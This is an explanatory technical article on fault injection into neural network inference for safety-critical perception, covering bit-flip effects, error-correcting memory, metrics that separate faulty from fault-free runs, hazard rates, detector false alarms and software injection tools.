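# Fault injection in neural network inference, and why faulty and fault-free runs of safety-critical perception are validated separately

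## How a hardware fault enters a neural network computation

Fault injection is a method of testing a computer system by corrupting it on purpose. An engineer changes a value in a running computation, lets the computation finish and compares the result with that of an uncorrupted run on the same input. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied the method to neural network inference, the stage at which a trained network processes new data. Much of this work concerns perception networks, which cars and robots use to find pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles in camera images.

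A perception network can fail in two ways. It can carry out every multiplication correctly and still miss a cyclist because its training did not prepare it for that cyclist in that light. Or the hardware can corrupt a number during the computation, causing the network to miss a cyclist it would otherwise have detected. Engineers use fault injection to study the second kind of failure. The two may look the same to a passenger, but engineers have to measure them separately because their causes, rates and remedies differ.

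### What the network computes

A convolutional neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer a small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the input. At each position the hardware multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products:

output = bias + Σ (weight × input)

The sum runs over the filter's window, often three by three, and over all input channels. The results from all positions form a grid called a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps. An activation function then transforms each number. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A pooling layer shrinks the map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two patch. Some networks end in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input.

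A neural network computes with weights and activations. Weights are set during training and stay in memory, unchanged from image to image, for as long as the system runs. Activations are intermediate results that the hardware computes afresh for each image. A corrupted weight therefore affects the computation for every image until the system reloads it, while a corrupted activation, which many papers call a neuron fault, affects only one inference.

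The arithmetic usually runs on an accelerator, a chip built for multiplying and adding in parallel. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, describe the general layout as an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier and an adder, that receives data from main memory through an on-chip buffer. Fetching data takes time and energy, so designers have the chip fetch a weight or an activation once and use it many times. This reuse also determines how far an error in a single value can spread.

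### What an object detector returns

An image classifier produces a ranked list of labels for the whole picture. An object detector produces a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards low-scoring and duplicate boxes.

An evaluator compares the list with the ground truth, which is the set of objects in the scene according to human labels or a simulator. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels out of 120 and score 0.67. A shift of 4 pixels lowers the score to 0.43. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) accept a match when the IoU is at least 0.5 and the classes agree, and they use an assignment algorithm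 to find the best overall pairing of predicted and real objects in each image.

A box that matches a real object is a true positive. A box that matches no real object is a false positive, or ghost object, and a real object with no matching box is a false negative. Detectors make both kinds of error even on fault-free hardware, and one misplaced box can cause both. If the network draws a pedestrian's box too far to the left, the evaluator records a ghost object where the box is and a missed pedestrian where the person is.

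### Where faults come from and how long they last

Much of the research starts with faults caused by particles. Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no charge and cannot disturb a circuit by itself, but when it strikes an atomic nucleus inside the chip, the collision can release charged fragments. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging are already charged. In either case, if a storage cell collects more than its critical charge, the stored bit flips. The flip doesn't damage the cell, which works again after the next write. *V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on checking matrix multiplications for errors, notes that the critical charge fell dramatically between 28-nanometre and 5-nanometre manufacturing, so weaker particles can now flip a bit. It is less clear whether a given chip has more flips as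 a result, since a smaller cell is also a smaller target.

Some faults occur because lowering the supply voltage to save energy makes cells in on-chip memory unreliable. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) models a network whose data pass through such memory. The input image picks up random bit errors once, but the activations pick up new errors after every block of layers, when they return to memory.

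Transistors switch more slowly as they age, and a signal that arrives after the clock tick can leave the wrong bit stored. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is part of a line of research on how this affects networks. Some chips also leave the factory with defects. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) represents these as bits in the multiply-and-add units that stay stuck at 0 or 1 regardless of what is written to them. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) explores ways to keep such chips in use and points to built-in self-tests to find the defects.

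A transient fault happens once and disappears when the system overwrites the affected value, while a permanent fault remains. An intermittent fault comes and goes with temperature, timing or the pattern of stored data.

A particle strike is over almost at once, but the error it causes can last much longer, depending on where it hits. If it hits an activation, the next image overwrites the error. If it hits a stored weight, the error lasts until something reloads that weight. At 30 frames a second, a camera would feed 108,000 frames through the corrupted network in an hour. Experiments often simplify this. In their transient tests, Qutub and colleagues undo the bit flip after a single image, for weights as well as activations.

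### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether internal or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant. For example, a memory cell stuck at 1 has no effect as long as the correct value is 1, but the fault becomes active when the cell should hold a 0.

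The chain repeats at every level. A wrong product is a failure of the multiplier and a fault for the network that relies on it. A box missing from the detector's list is in turn a fault for the software that plans the car's path. Research on neural networks usually shortens the chain and calls the flipped bit, which an injection tool can control, the fault.

Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons: the system may contain planned or accidental redundancy, and it may never use the damaged part of its state or may overwrite it first. Both conditions are common in convolutional networks.

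Researchers classify the effect of a fault by comparing the output with that of a fault-free run on the same input, often called the golden run. If the output is unchanged, the fault was masked. If the output changed with no crash or warning, the result is a silent data corruption (SDC). A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is revealed by a crash, a hang or an invalid number, but is not corrected. A critical error is an SDC that matters for safety, by a criterion that each study has to state. In an example from Li and colleagues in 2017, a flipped bit causes a self-driving car's network to classify a truck ahead as a bird, and the car may not brake in time. A drop in a confidence score from 0.91 to 0.90 also changes the output, but would not be considered critical.

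The boundaries between these classes depend on the study. For most of their 2017 results, Li and colleagues counted an SDC when the classifier's top-ranked label changed. Qutub and colleagues count one when the number of false positives or false negatives in an image changes and no infinite or invalid number has appeared; if one has, they record a DUE. This is reasonable because software can easily test for invalid numbers, but in a car whose software lacks that test, a fault the study records as a DUE would be silent. In floating-point arithmetic, an invalid number never counts as greater than 0.5, so a filter that keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.5 would drop a pedestrian whose score had become invalid, with no crash or error message.

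Engineers measure the rate of such events in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one event per billion device-hours. A million cars that each run 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours, so a component rated at 10 FIT would produce about three events a year across the fleet. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 FIT as the ceiling for soft errors on a whole automotive chip at the strictest level of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

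A FIT figure needs a statement of which event it counts. The 2017 calculation by Li and colleagues shows why:

SDC rate = Σ (raw fault rate per megabit × size in megabits × probability that a fault causes an SDC)

The sum covers every part of the chip. For a 16-nanometre process, the raw rate is projected to be 20.49 FIT per megabit, based on measurements of older 28-nanometre chips. The main buffer in the scaled-up accelerator holds 784 kilobytes, or roughly 6 megabits, which gives about 125 bit flips per billion hours. If, for illustration, one flip in a hundred changed the top-ranked label, the same buffer would have an SDC rate of about 1.3 FIT. If only some of the changed labels endanger anyone, the rate of critical errors is lower again.

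### One flipped bit

How much damage a flip does depends first on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits form a whole number E between 0 and 255, and for ordinary numbers the value is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For 0.5, the exponent field E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction is zero. Flipping the leading 0 to 1 is dangerous because it raises E to 254 and changes the value from 0.5 to 2^127.

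| Bit of 0.5 that flips | E afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 126 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 254 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 62 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 126 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 126 | about 0.50000006 |

The format reserves E = 255 for infinity if the fraction is zero and for "not a number" (NaN) otherwise. The number 1.0 has E = 127, or 01111111, and a zero fraction, so the same flip of the top exponent bit turns it into infinity. The number 1.5 has the same exponent but a fraction of 0.5, so it becomes NaN. From 2.0 upwards, the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it reduces the value to zero or nearly zero. This is why flips from 0 to 1 do more harm than flips from 1 to 0, as injection experiments confirm.

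Trained weights tend to be close to zero. Qutub and colleagues point out that flipping one bit of a weight therefore seldom produces infinity or NaN, which require all eight exponent bits to be 1. The flip instead produces a huge but valid number, which a check for invalid numbers does not detect.

The size of the error a bit flip can cause depends on the number format. BF16, a 16-bit format, has the same eight exponent bits as 32-bit floating point, so a flip can change a value by about as much. The older 16-bit half-precision format has only five exponent bits, and the worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. An 8-bit integer has no exponent. It ranges from −128 to 127, and the worst flip changes it by 128 steps. If each step represents 0.02, the error is 2.56, which is still within the range of values the layer normally produces.

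An "8-bit" network uses more than eight bits for the running sum of many products, because the sum needs more room than the products' inputs. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults* studies a small design with 4-bit weights and activations but a 10-bit sum, whose top bit is worth 512. Large errors in the sum can cancel by accident. In one of the paper's cases, a stuck bit produces an excess of exactly 1,024, which wraps around to zero because the sum has only 10 bits.

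### How a bad value spreads or disappears

If the corrupted activation of 1.7 × 10^38 sits in a buffer in front of a convolutional layer with 64 three-by-three filters, each filter's window covers it at nine positions as the filter slides across the map. The bad value therefore enters 9 × 64 = 576 sums. Where its weight is 0.1, the sum is about 1.7 × 10^37, and the other inputs' contributions are lost because adding 3 or 4 to a 32-bit number of that size does not change it.

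Where the weight is negative, the sum is hugely negative and ReLU sets it to zero. This removes the huge value but can leave a smaller error, for example if the correct result was 2.4. Positive sums pass through ReLU unchanged, and max pooling keeps them because each is the largest value in its patch. A three-by-three block always overlaps four two-by-two patches, so up to four huge values per map remain after pooling. The next three-by-three convolution spreads these over up to 16 positions in each of its output maps. If a sum exceeds the format's limit of about 3.4 × 10^38, it becomes infinite, and adding positive and negative infinity gives NaN.

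Small errors tend to disappear before they reach the output. If a sum should be −3.0 but comes out as −0.7, ReLU sets it to zero either way. Pooling discards a faulty value if it was not the largest in its patch and still is not. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, running in 16-bit floating point, Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling masked an average of 84.36% of injected faults before the last layer. Layers that normalize each value against its neighbours also shrink outliers. Fully connected layers instead spread an error to all their outputs, and few layers remain after them to mask it.

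The effect of a bit flip depends on where it occurs. The 2017 study by Li and colleagues separates faults in the datapath, meaning the latches (small storage elements) inside the multipliers and adders, from faults in buffers. The hardware reads a datapath value once, so a flip there corrupts a single sum, whereas a flip in a buffer may corrupt hundreds of sums because the hardware can reuse the stored value.

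If a fault changes a weight from 0.05 to 1.7 × 10^37, it corrupts every position in the feature map produced by that weight's filter, except where the input multiplied by the weight is exactly zero. ReLU can produce many such zeros. The next convolutional layer normally uses the corrupted map to compute each of its own maps, so the error spreads to all of them.

Most single faults do not change the network's output, whichever of these routes they take. The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues collects estimates from several studies in which roughly 0.1% to 1.6% of faults changed the output, though the studies injected faults in different places and used different number formats.

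### What error-correcting memory protects

The usual defence for stored data is an error-correcting code (ECC), which keeps extra check bits beside each word of memory. The most common version, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) applies it to network weights.

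The code numbers the bit positions from 1. Positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on hold parity bits, and data bits fill the rest. Each parity bit records whether the number of 1s in its group is odd or even. A position's binary form determines its groups. For example, 6 is 4 + 2, so parity bits 4 and 2 cover position 6. One more parity bit covers the entire word. On every read, the memory controller recomputes the parities and compares them with the stored ones. If bit 6 has flipped, checks 2 and 4 fail, so the controller adds 2 and 4 to find the position and flips the bit back.

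The overall parity distinguishes one flipped bit from two. If some checks fail and the overall parity is also wrong, one bit has flipped, and the controller can correct it. If checks fail but the overall parity is right, two bits have flipped, and the controller can detect the error but not correct it. If only the overall parity is wrong, the parity bit itself has flipped. Server memory commonly uses 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. When two bits flip, an ordinary system would report an error, but Raji and colleagues set the whole weight to zero and continue, reasoning that a missing weight does less harm than a wildly wrong one.

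ECC does not protect against every fault. Three flips in one word can look like a single flip, in which case the controller flips a correct bit and reports a successful correction. A permanently stuck bit uses up the one error the code can correct in that word, so a further particle strike there produces a double error. Check bits also take up chip area and use energy, and Qutub and colleagues note that designers typically apply ECC only to selected parts of a chip.

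ECC's largest gap is that it protects stored numbers but not the arithmetic that produces them. According to Li and colleagues (2025), the latches in the datapath become the weak point once all the buffers have ECC. If a bit flip in a latch at the multiplier's output turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, the buffer computes check bits from the wrong value and stores both, so the error goes undetected on every later read.

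## Why faulty and fault-free runs answer different questions

Some faults get past error-correcting memory, so engineers need to know how they affect the network's output. Comparing only the network's overall accuracy on the same labelled images with and without a fault discards much of this information, because two runs can have similar accuracy while disagreeing about many individual images.

### Two facts about every image

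Injection experiments produce pairs of outputs, one from a faulty run and one from a fault-free run on the same input. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulate an accelerator register by register. They run each image once without a fault to obtain the golden reference, then run it many more times, each time flipping one bit in a random register at a random clock cycle. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) run all the images once without a fault. They then put a stuck bit into one weight, run all the images again, and release the bit before moving to the next weight.

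If the images have labels, each pair shows whether the fault-free output was right and whether the faulty output was right. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly without a fault. With a fault, 20 images go from right to wrong, 3 from wrong to right, and 5 from one wrong answer to another.

| | Right in the faulty run | Wrong in the faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the fault-free run** | Kept: 880 | Lost: 20 |
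| **Wrong in the fault-free run** | Repaired: 3 | Wrong in both: 97 (92 with the same answer, 5 with a different one) |

The bottom row covers cases where the golden run is itself wrong about the scene. If the network misses the same cyclist in both the golden and faulty runs, the fault was masked, but the cyclist is still in danger. A fault can also repair an error by pushing a score the right way, but this happens by luck, so designers can't rely on it.

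### One experiment, several error rates

Researchers have condensed tables like this one into a single figure in at least five ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 90.0% − 88.3% | 1.7 points | How many fewer images does the network get right overall? |
| Relative accuracy degradation | 1.7 ÷ 90 | 1.9% | What share of the original accuracy has gone? |
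| Lost right answers | 20 ÷ 900 | 2.2% | When the network would have been right, how often does the fault spoil the answer? |
| Flips between right and wrong | 23 ÷ 1,000 | 2.3% | How many answers changed from right to wrong or back? |
| Changed outputs | 28 ÷ 1,000 | 2.8% | How often does the fault reach the answer at all? |

The accuracy drop suits a product in which one mistake is about as serious as another, such as software that sorts holiday photographs. It subtracts the errors a fault happens to correct from the errors it introduces. This makes little sense in a car, where detecting a cyclist by luck on one street does not make up for missing a pedestrian on another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on compressing models, points out that a model can change 3% of its answers and keep the same accuracy if as many answers become right as become wrong.

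Counting changed outputs avoids the cancellation. It also needs no labels, only a golden run, so engineers can use it on any road footage they have. But it counts an output that a fault corrects the same as one that a fault makes wrong.

The share of correct answers lost comes closest to measuring the harm a fault does, since it excludes images the network would have got wrong anyway. But it also excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, and some of those matter. A network that mistakes a bus for a truck will probably still make the car brake. If a fault changes "truck" to "background", the car may not brake, yet the share of correct answers lost stays the same.

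Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, count correct answers that become wrong under a fault. Qutub and colleagues (2022) count changed outputs, including improvements. They note that results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define failure and SDC differently. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) reports both the relative degradation and the number of changed predictions. The flips measure comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models. It excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about them.

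One paper may therefore report 1.7 points and another 2.8% for the same experiment. Readers cannot convert one figure into the other without the underlying counts. An accuracy drop of 1.7 points could come from 17 losses and no repairs, with as few as 1.7% of the outputs changed, or from 57 losses and 40 repairs, with at least 9.7% changed.

Severity labels are also hard to compare across papers. In *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022), a "critical" silent data corruption (SDC) is a misprediction. Ruospo and colleagues call a fault "unsafe" if the top predicted class changes, or if it stays the same but its confidence moves by more than 5%. The same set of faults would normally score worse under their rule.

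In real networks, the loss of accuracy can differ from the share of inferences that are critical. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) injected about 16,640 single-bit weight faults into several classifiers and ran 10,000 test images for each fault. One classifier, ResNet-18, lost 2.28 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, while 2.46% of its inferences were critical. The gap of 0.18 points comes from images that the network misclassified even without a fault. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same architecture is 99.63% accurate, which leaves almost no such images, and both figures are 2.55.

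Counting faults instead of inferences can reverse a ranking of networks by robustness. On CIFAR-10, only 0.34% of inferences were critical in LeNet, a much smaller and older network, which makes it look seven times as robust as ResNet-18. Yet 1,158 of the faults in LeNet were critical for at least one image, against 826 in ResNet-18. The rankings differ because a critical fault affected, on average, about half of all images in ResNet-18 and about one in twenty in LeNet, as calculated by dividing critical inferences by critical faults. If a permanent fault in a vehicle makes the network fail on every other frame, the network will probably fail its next self-test, but it may pass if it fails only on every twentieth.

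### Splitting the hazard rate

None of these percentages says how often anything happens on the road. For that an engineer needs a rate per hour:

h = h₀ + λ × c

Here h is the rate of hazardous perception errors from all causes, h₀ is the rate on fault-free hardware, λ is the number of faults per hour and c is the chance that a fault is critical. The formula assumes that faults are rare enough to take up a negligible share of driving time. It also counts the consequences of each fault as one event, however many frames the fault corrupts.

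Geissler and colleagues use a similar split for the part of the risk that comes from hardware. For each type of fault they write:

P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

They then multiply each result by the severity of the outcome and add up the products across fault types. P(failure) is the chance that the fault occurs, which they treat as a fixed property of the hardware that monitoring the network cannot change. The bracket adds the chance that a detector misses the fault to the chance that the correction fails, which slightly overstates the risk because both can happen at once. The formula has no h₀ because it covers only hardware faults.

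The terms would have to be measured differently. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that h₀ is one hazardous error per 1,000 hours, λ is 1,000 FIT (one fault per million hours), and c, the fraction of faults that are critical, is one in a hundred. Then λ × c is one event per 100 million hours, or 10 FIT.

A test fleet that drives 10,000 hours should encounter about ten hazardous errors on working hardware, enough for a rough estimate of h₀. It has about a 1% chance of encountering any hardware fault and about a one in 10,000 chance of encountering a critical one. To see one critical fault on average, 1,000 cars would have to drive continuously for more than eleven years. Ordinary testing therefore estimates little besides h₀. The exception is a car with an unnoticed permanent defect. Every run in that car is faulty, and its errors are counted in the estimate of h₀.

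An injection campaign, by contrast, can estimate c but not λ. With 50,000 injected faults, the same c of 1% would produce about 500 critical events, and a computer could generate them in days. But the experimenter chose the number of faults, so the number of critical events gives no information about λ. Jonckers and colleagues accordingly define two probabilities, both conditional on a flip having happened in a given register: the probability that it changes the network's numerical output without changing the class, and the probability that it changes the class. Converting these to a rate per hour requires the rate at which those registers flip, which has to come from particle-beam tests or from records of hardware in service. Injecting more faults also wouldn't show how often the network misses cyclists on a fault-free chip.

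Adding the two terms into a single figure would hide the smaller one. Ten observed errors carry a statistical uncertainty of about three, so the fleet's estimate of h₀ is uncertain by roughly 3 errors per 10,000 hours. That is about 30,000 times the contribution of hardware faults. A design change that doubled c, or a new detector that cut it by nine tenths, would not visibly change the sum.

The fault term is worth measuring even though, with these numbers, faults cause only one hazard in 100,000. Better training can lower h₀ without making the memory cells any more reliable, so the share of hazards due to faults grows as networks improve. The term is also small only if λ and c are, and nobody knows that c is small until someone has injected faults. Faults can strike in easy scenes too. A flipped exponent bit can erase a pedestrian in the middle of the road at noon, even if fault-free tests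 show that the network practically never misses one there. Functional-safety standards also set separate requirements for random hardware faults.

### Why a good detector can be wrong almost every time it sounds

The same separation applies to detectors, the software or circuits that monitor an inference and raise an alarm when its numbers look corrupted. Researchers often summarize a detector by its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, but precision depends on how many faulty runs the experimenter includes in the test.

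Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in one fault-free frame out of 10,000. In a test on 10,000 faulty and 10,000 fault-free frames, it would raise 9,900 correct alarms and one false alarm, for a precision of 99.99%.

In a car that processes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, the same detector raises about 11 false alarms an hour. If the hardware has a fault rate of 1,000 FIT, a fault occurs once in a million hours. The detector raises nearly 11 million false alarms in that time, so its precision is about one in 11 million. Its precision is this low because the share of faulty frames has fallen from a half to one in 108 billion. Even if the true fault rate were 1,000 times higher than assumed, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real.

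Coverage should therefore be reported from faulty runs and false alarms separately from fault-free runs, preferably as a rate per hour. Whether 11 false alarms an hour are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If the computer only repeats the inference, each false alarm adds a delay of a few hundredths of a second. If the car makes an emergency stop, the detector is unusable. False alarms may also cluster because neighbouring video frames look alike, and 11 alarms within one second need a different response from 11 spread over an hour.

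Geissler and colleagues, for instance, report precisions between 0.82 and 1.0 for their detector, but they injected a fault into every image, so these figures do not predict its precision on the road. Their detector also raised no false alarms in fault-free tests, which is more relevant to service, but the test sets had only about 1,000 images. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The result is therefore compatible with a false alarm in 0.3% of frames, or 324 an hour at 30 frames a second. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm an hour takes at least 324,000 fault-free frames, about three hours of video, and considerably more if one accounts for the similarity of neighbouring frames.

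### When two fault-free runs disagree

All these comparisons depend on the golden run being repeatable, and on a graphics processor (GPU) it may not be. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with numbers rounded to one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Subtracting 5 from 4 first gives −1, and adding 7 gives 6.

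The three researchers ran the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 hardware configurations and obtained up to 26 different output vectors for a single model and image. Repeated runs on the same CPU always gave the same output. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied from one run to the next, and 33 repetitions on a single Nvidia P100 produced four different results. The GPU outputs varied because, before the first inference, the software times several algorithms once each for every convolution and keeps the fastest. Small delays elsewhere in the machine can change which algorithm is fastest, and different algorithms round differently.

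*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, in current practice, repeated runs on a single device typically agree, and results start to differ when a computation moves to another GPU architecture. This is compatible with what Schlögl and colleagues found, because they started a new session for every repetition, so the software repeated its speed comparison each time, and they used a 2021 release of TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks. Making the golden run and the faulty run on the same device in the same session is a sensible precaution. Engineers can also force the software to use deterministic operations, though *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) found that this slowed inference on a GPU.

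An experimenter who counts every differing digit as a changed output can record corruption where there was no fault, so the definition of "changed" needs a tolerance. A tolerance on the raw numbers solves most of this problem, since a shift in the sixth decimal place seldom affects a decision. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes a similar point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless while the leading class is well ahead and affects the result only when it changes which class leads. Schlögl and colleagues found that label changes were rare. Such changes do occur near a threshold, however. If a detector keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.5, a fault-free repeat that moves a score from 0.50001 to 0.49999 removes an object from the list.

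A numerical tolerance cannot prevent labels from changing between fault-free runs, but an experimenter can measure how often they change. *Sirius-Tiamat*, which studies compressed models, reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and input orders and counts how many answers change. For fault injection, the equivalent is to repeat the fault-free run. If 2 images in 10,000 change label between fault-free runs, a campaign in which 280 change is measuring the effect of faults, while 3 changes would be too close to the fault-free rate to attribute to faults.

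Geissler and colleagues noticed that the number of infinite and invalid values differed slightly between CPUs and GPUs, and between batch sizes on the same GPU. The same injected fault can therefore count as a DUE on one machine and an SDC on another.

### Faults and hard inputs

A more serious problem with keeping the two kinds of result separate is that some combinations of faults and operating conditions may go untested. An engineer might test a network at night on healthy hardware, then inject faults using daytime images, and find both results acceptable. Neither test covers a fault at night, which could be worse than either result suggests.

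Hard images should be more fragile under faults that cause small numerical errors, because their top two scores are close together. Suppose a network scores an image 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "background". An error of 0.02 in the pedestrian score can change the answer. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.01, the same error would not change it.

Several experiments show that the effect of a fault depends on the input image. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, flipped random bits in the inputs and layers of an image classifier and an object detector, and found that some images were highly sensitive while others were hardly affected. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, report that for vision transformers, a newer type of image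 network, selecting test images by the network's confidence can change the measured failure rate by up to a factor of ten. They found this both in software and under a neutron beam, and warn that a small random sample can badly underestimate the rate. Ruospo and colleagues found that unsafe outcomes peaked for a crowded picture of several horses, in which the faulty detector reported one sheep. They tested that detector on only seven images, so this result is more an illustration than a measurement.

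A network's overall accuracy also seems to affect how often a fault changes its output. Jonckers and colleagues ran nearly the same small network on two tasks. On handwritten digits, where the network was 98.6% accurate, a bit flip in the most sensitive register changed the class at most about 2.5% of the time. On colour photographs, where it was 70.8% accurate, a flip changed the class up to 30% of the time. They attribute the increase to smaller margins, though the task and the number of input channels changed along with the accuracy.

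A harder task does not always make critical inferences more common. In the experiments by Bellarmino and colleagues, moving from digits to photographs raised the rate of critical inferences in LeNet from 0.15% to 0.34%, but slightly lowered it in ResNet-18, from 2.55% to 2.46%. The size of the errors may explain the difference. The faults that mattered in ResNet-18 spoiled the results for about half of all images on average, and an error on the order of 10^37 will overwhelm a wide margin as easily as a narrow one. If so, difficulty matters most for faults that cause moderate errors, and an engineer cannot tell in advance how strong the effect will be in a given network.

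The engineer can measure the interaction by crossing the two factors in the experiment. This means sorting the images by condition, for example day and night, and running every image both without a fault and with the same list of faults. Each condition then has its own h₀ and c, and a difference in c between conditions shows the interaction. A single average for c would hide it. A single accuracy for all the faulty runs would also hide it, because the network makes more mistakes at night even without a fault. The engineer can tell which night-time errors are due to the fault only by comparing each faulty run with the fault-free run on the same image.

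Suppose the chance that a fault is critical turns out to be 1% by day and 10% at night. With 90% daytime images, the test set as a whole gives a c of 1.9%. A fleet that does half its driving in the dark would have a c of 5.5%, almost three times as high, on identical hardware. The hazard rate for any fleet follows from the separate values:

h = Σ (share of driving time in a condition × (h₀ in that condition + λ × c in that condition))

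Testing under every condition takes more computation, because each one needs enough images and enough faults for a reliable estimate. At one millisecond per inference, Bellarmino and colleagues estimate that a full campaign of 16,640 faults on 10,000 images would take 1.93 days for one small classifier, and large detectors take far longer per image. They propose saving time by running only the images that are hard for the network to classify, which reveal nearly all the faults that are critical for any image in the set. This works for finding dangerous faults, but it does not give the value of c in service, because hard images are overrepresented. To estimate that value, the engineer has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

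## Software experiments on image classifiers

An engineer can inject a fault by running the network on an ordinary computer and overwriting one of its numbers. This needs no accelerator or particle beam, and the engineer knows exactly which bit changed. Image classifiers suit the method because each run produces one top-ranked label, which is easy to compare with the label from the fault-free run.

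### The steps of a campaign

Ruospo and colleagues write out the procedure sketched in the previous section as a short loop, and other campaigns broadly follow it:

1. Run the fault-free network on every test image and save the outputs.
2. Draw up a list of fault locations. For a stuck bit in a weight, a location consists of the layer, the connection, the bit and the value (0 or 1) at which the bit sticks.
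3. Corrupt the value at the first location.
4. Run the images again.
5. Compare each output with the golden output for the same image and log any difference.
6. Restore the original value and move on to the next location.

A tool can undo a bit flip by flipping the bit again, but to undo a stuck-at fault it needs a saved copy of the original value, because forcing a bit to 1 erases what it was before. If the tool fails to restore a value, faults accumulate and later results come from a network with several faults at once. Repeating the fault-free golden run at the end of the campaign would reveal this, because the outputs would no longer match the saved ones.

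In 2017, Li and colleagues tried four criteria for the comparison in step 5. These were whether the top label changed, whether the new top label was outside the golden run's top five, and whether the top label's confidence changed by more than 10% or by more than 20%. For networks with 1,000 classes, the choice of criterion hardly mattered, because a fault that changed the top label usually replaced it with a class from outside the top five and changed the confidence by more than 20%. In ConvNet, a small network with ten classes, half of all classes are in the top five, so faults met the top-five criterion much less often.

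Step 3 does not specify the corrupted value. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, tried three options for activations: a random floating-point number from the feature map's normal range, a random 8-bit integer, and an 8-bit integer with one flipped bit. On AlexNet, the flipped bit changed the label less often than the random values did, but each feature map's share of the total vulnerability was nearly the same under all three. Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, model hardware faults less closely, adding normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 to randomly chosen weights. Bit flips in a 32-bit floating-point weight instead cause mostly tiny changes and a few enormous ones. A crude error model may therefore be good enough to find the most vulnerable parts of a network, but an error rate measured with it does not apply to bit flips.

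### How injectors work inside a framework

Most researchers build and run their networks in PyTorch or TensorFlow, libraries that store the weights as arrays and compute layer by layer. Corrupting a weight in these libraries is simple. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes an injector that edits the saved weights before inference starts, so the network runs at full speed.

Activations are harder to corrupt than weights because they do not exist until a layer computes them, and the next layer uses them immediately. The injector has to change them between those two steps. PyTorch lets users attach functions called hooks, which run whenever a layer finishes and can alter its output. PyTorchFI, an injector from 2020, uses hooks to corrupt activations and can also corrupt weights.

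The first version of TensorFlow needed another approach because it turned the whole network into a fixed graph of operations before running it. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) presents an injector that works on this graph. According to Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, TensorFI patches every operation in the graph, which can cause errors when it does not support an operation. Their tool, InjectTF, copies the graph and wraps only the kinds of operation the user lists, each with a chosen fault probability.

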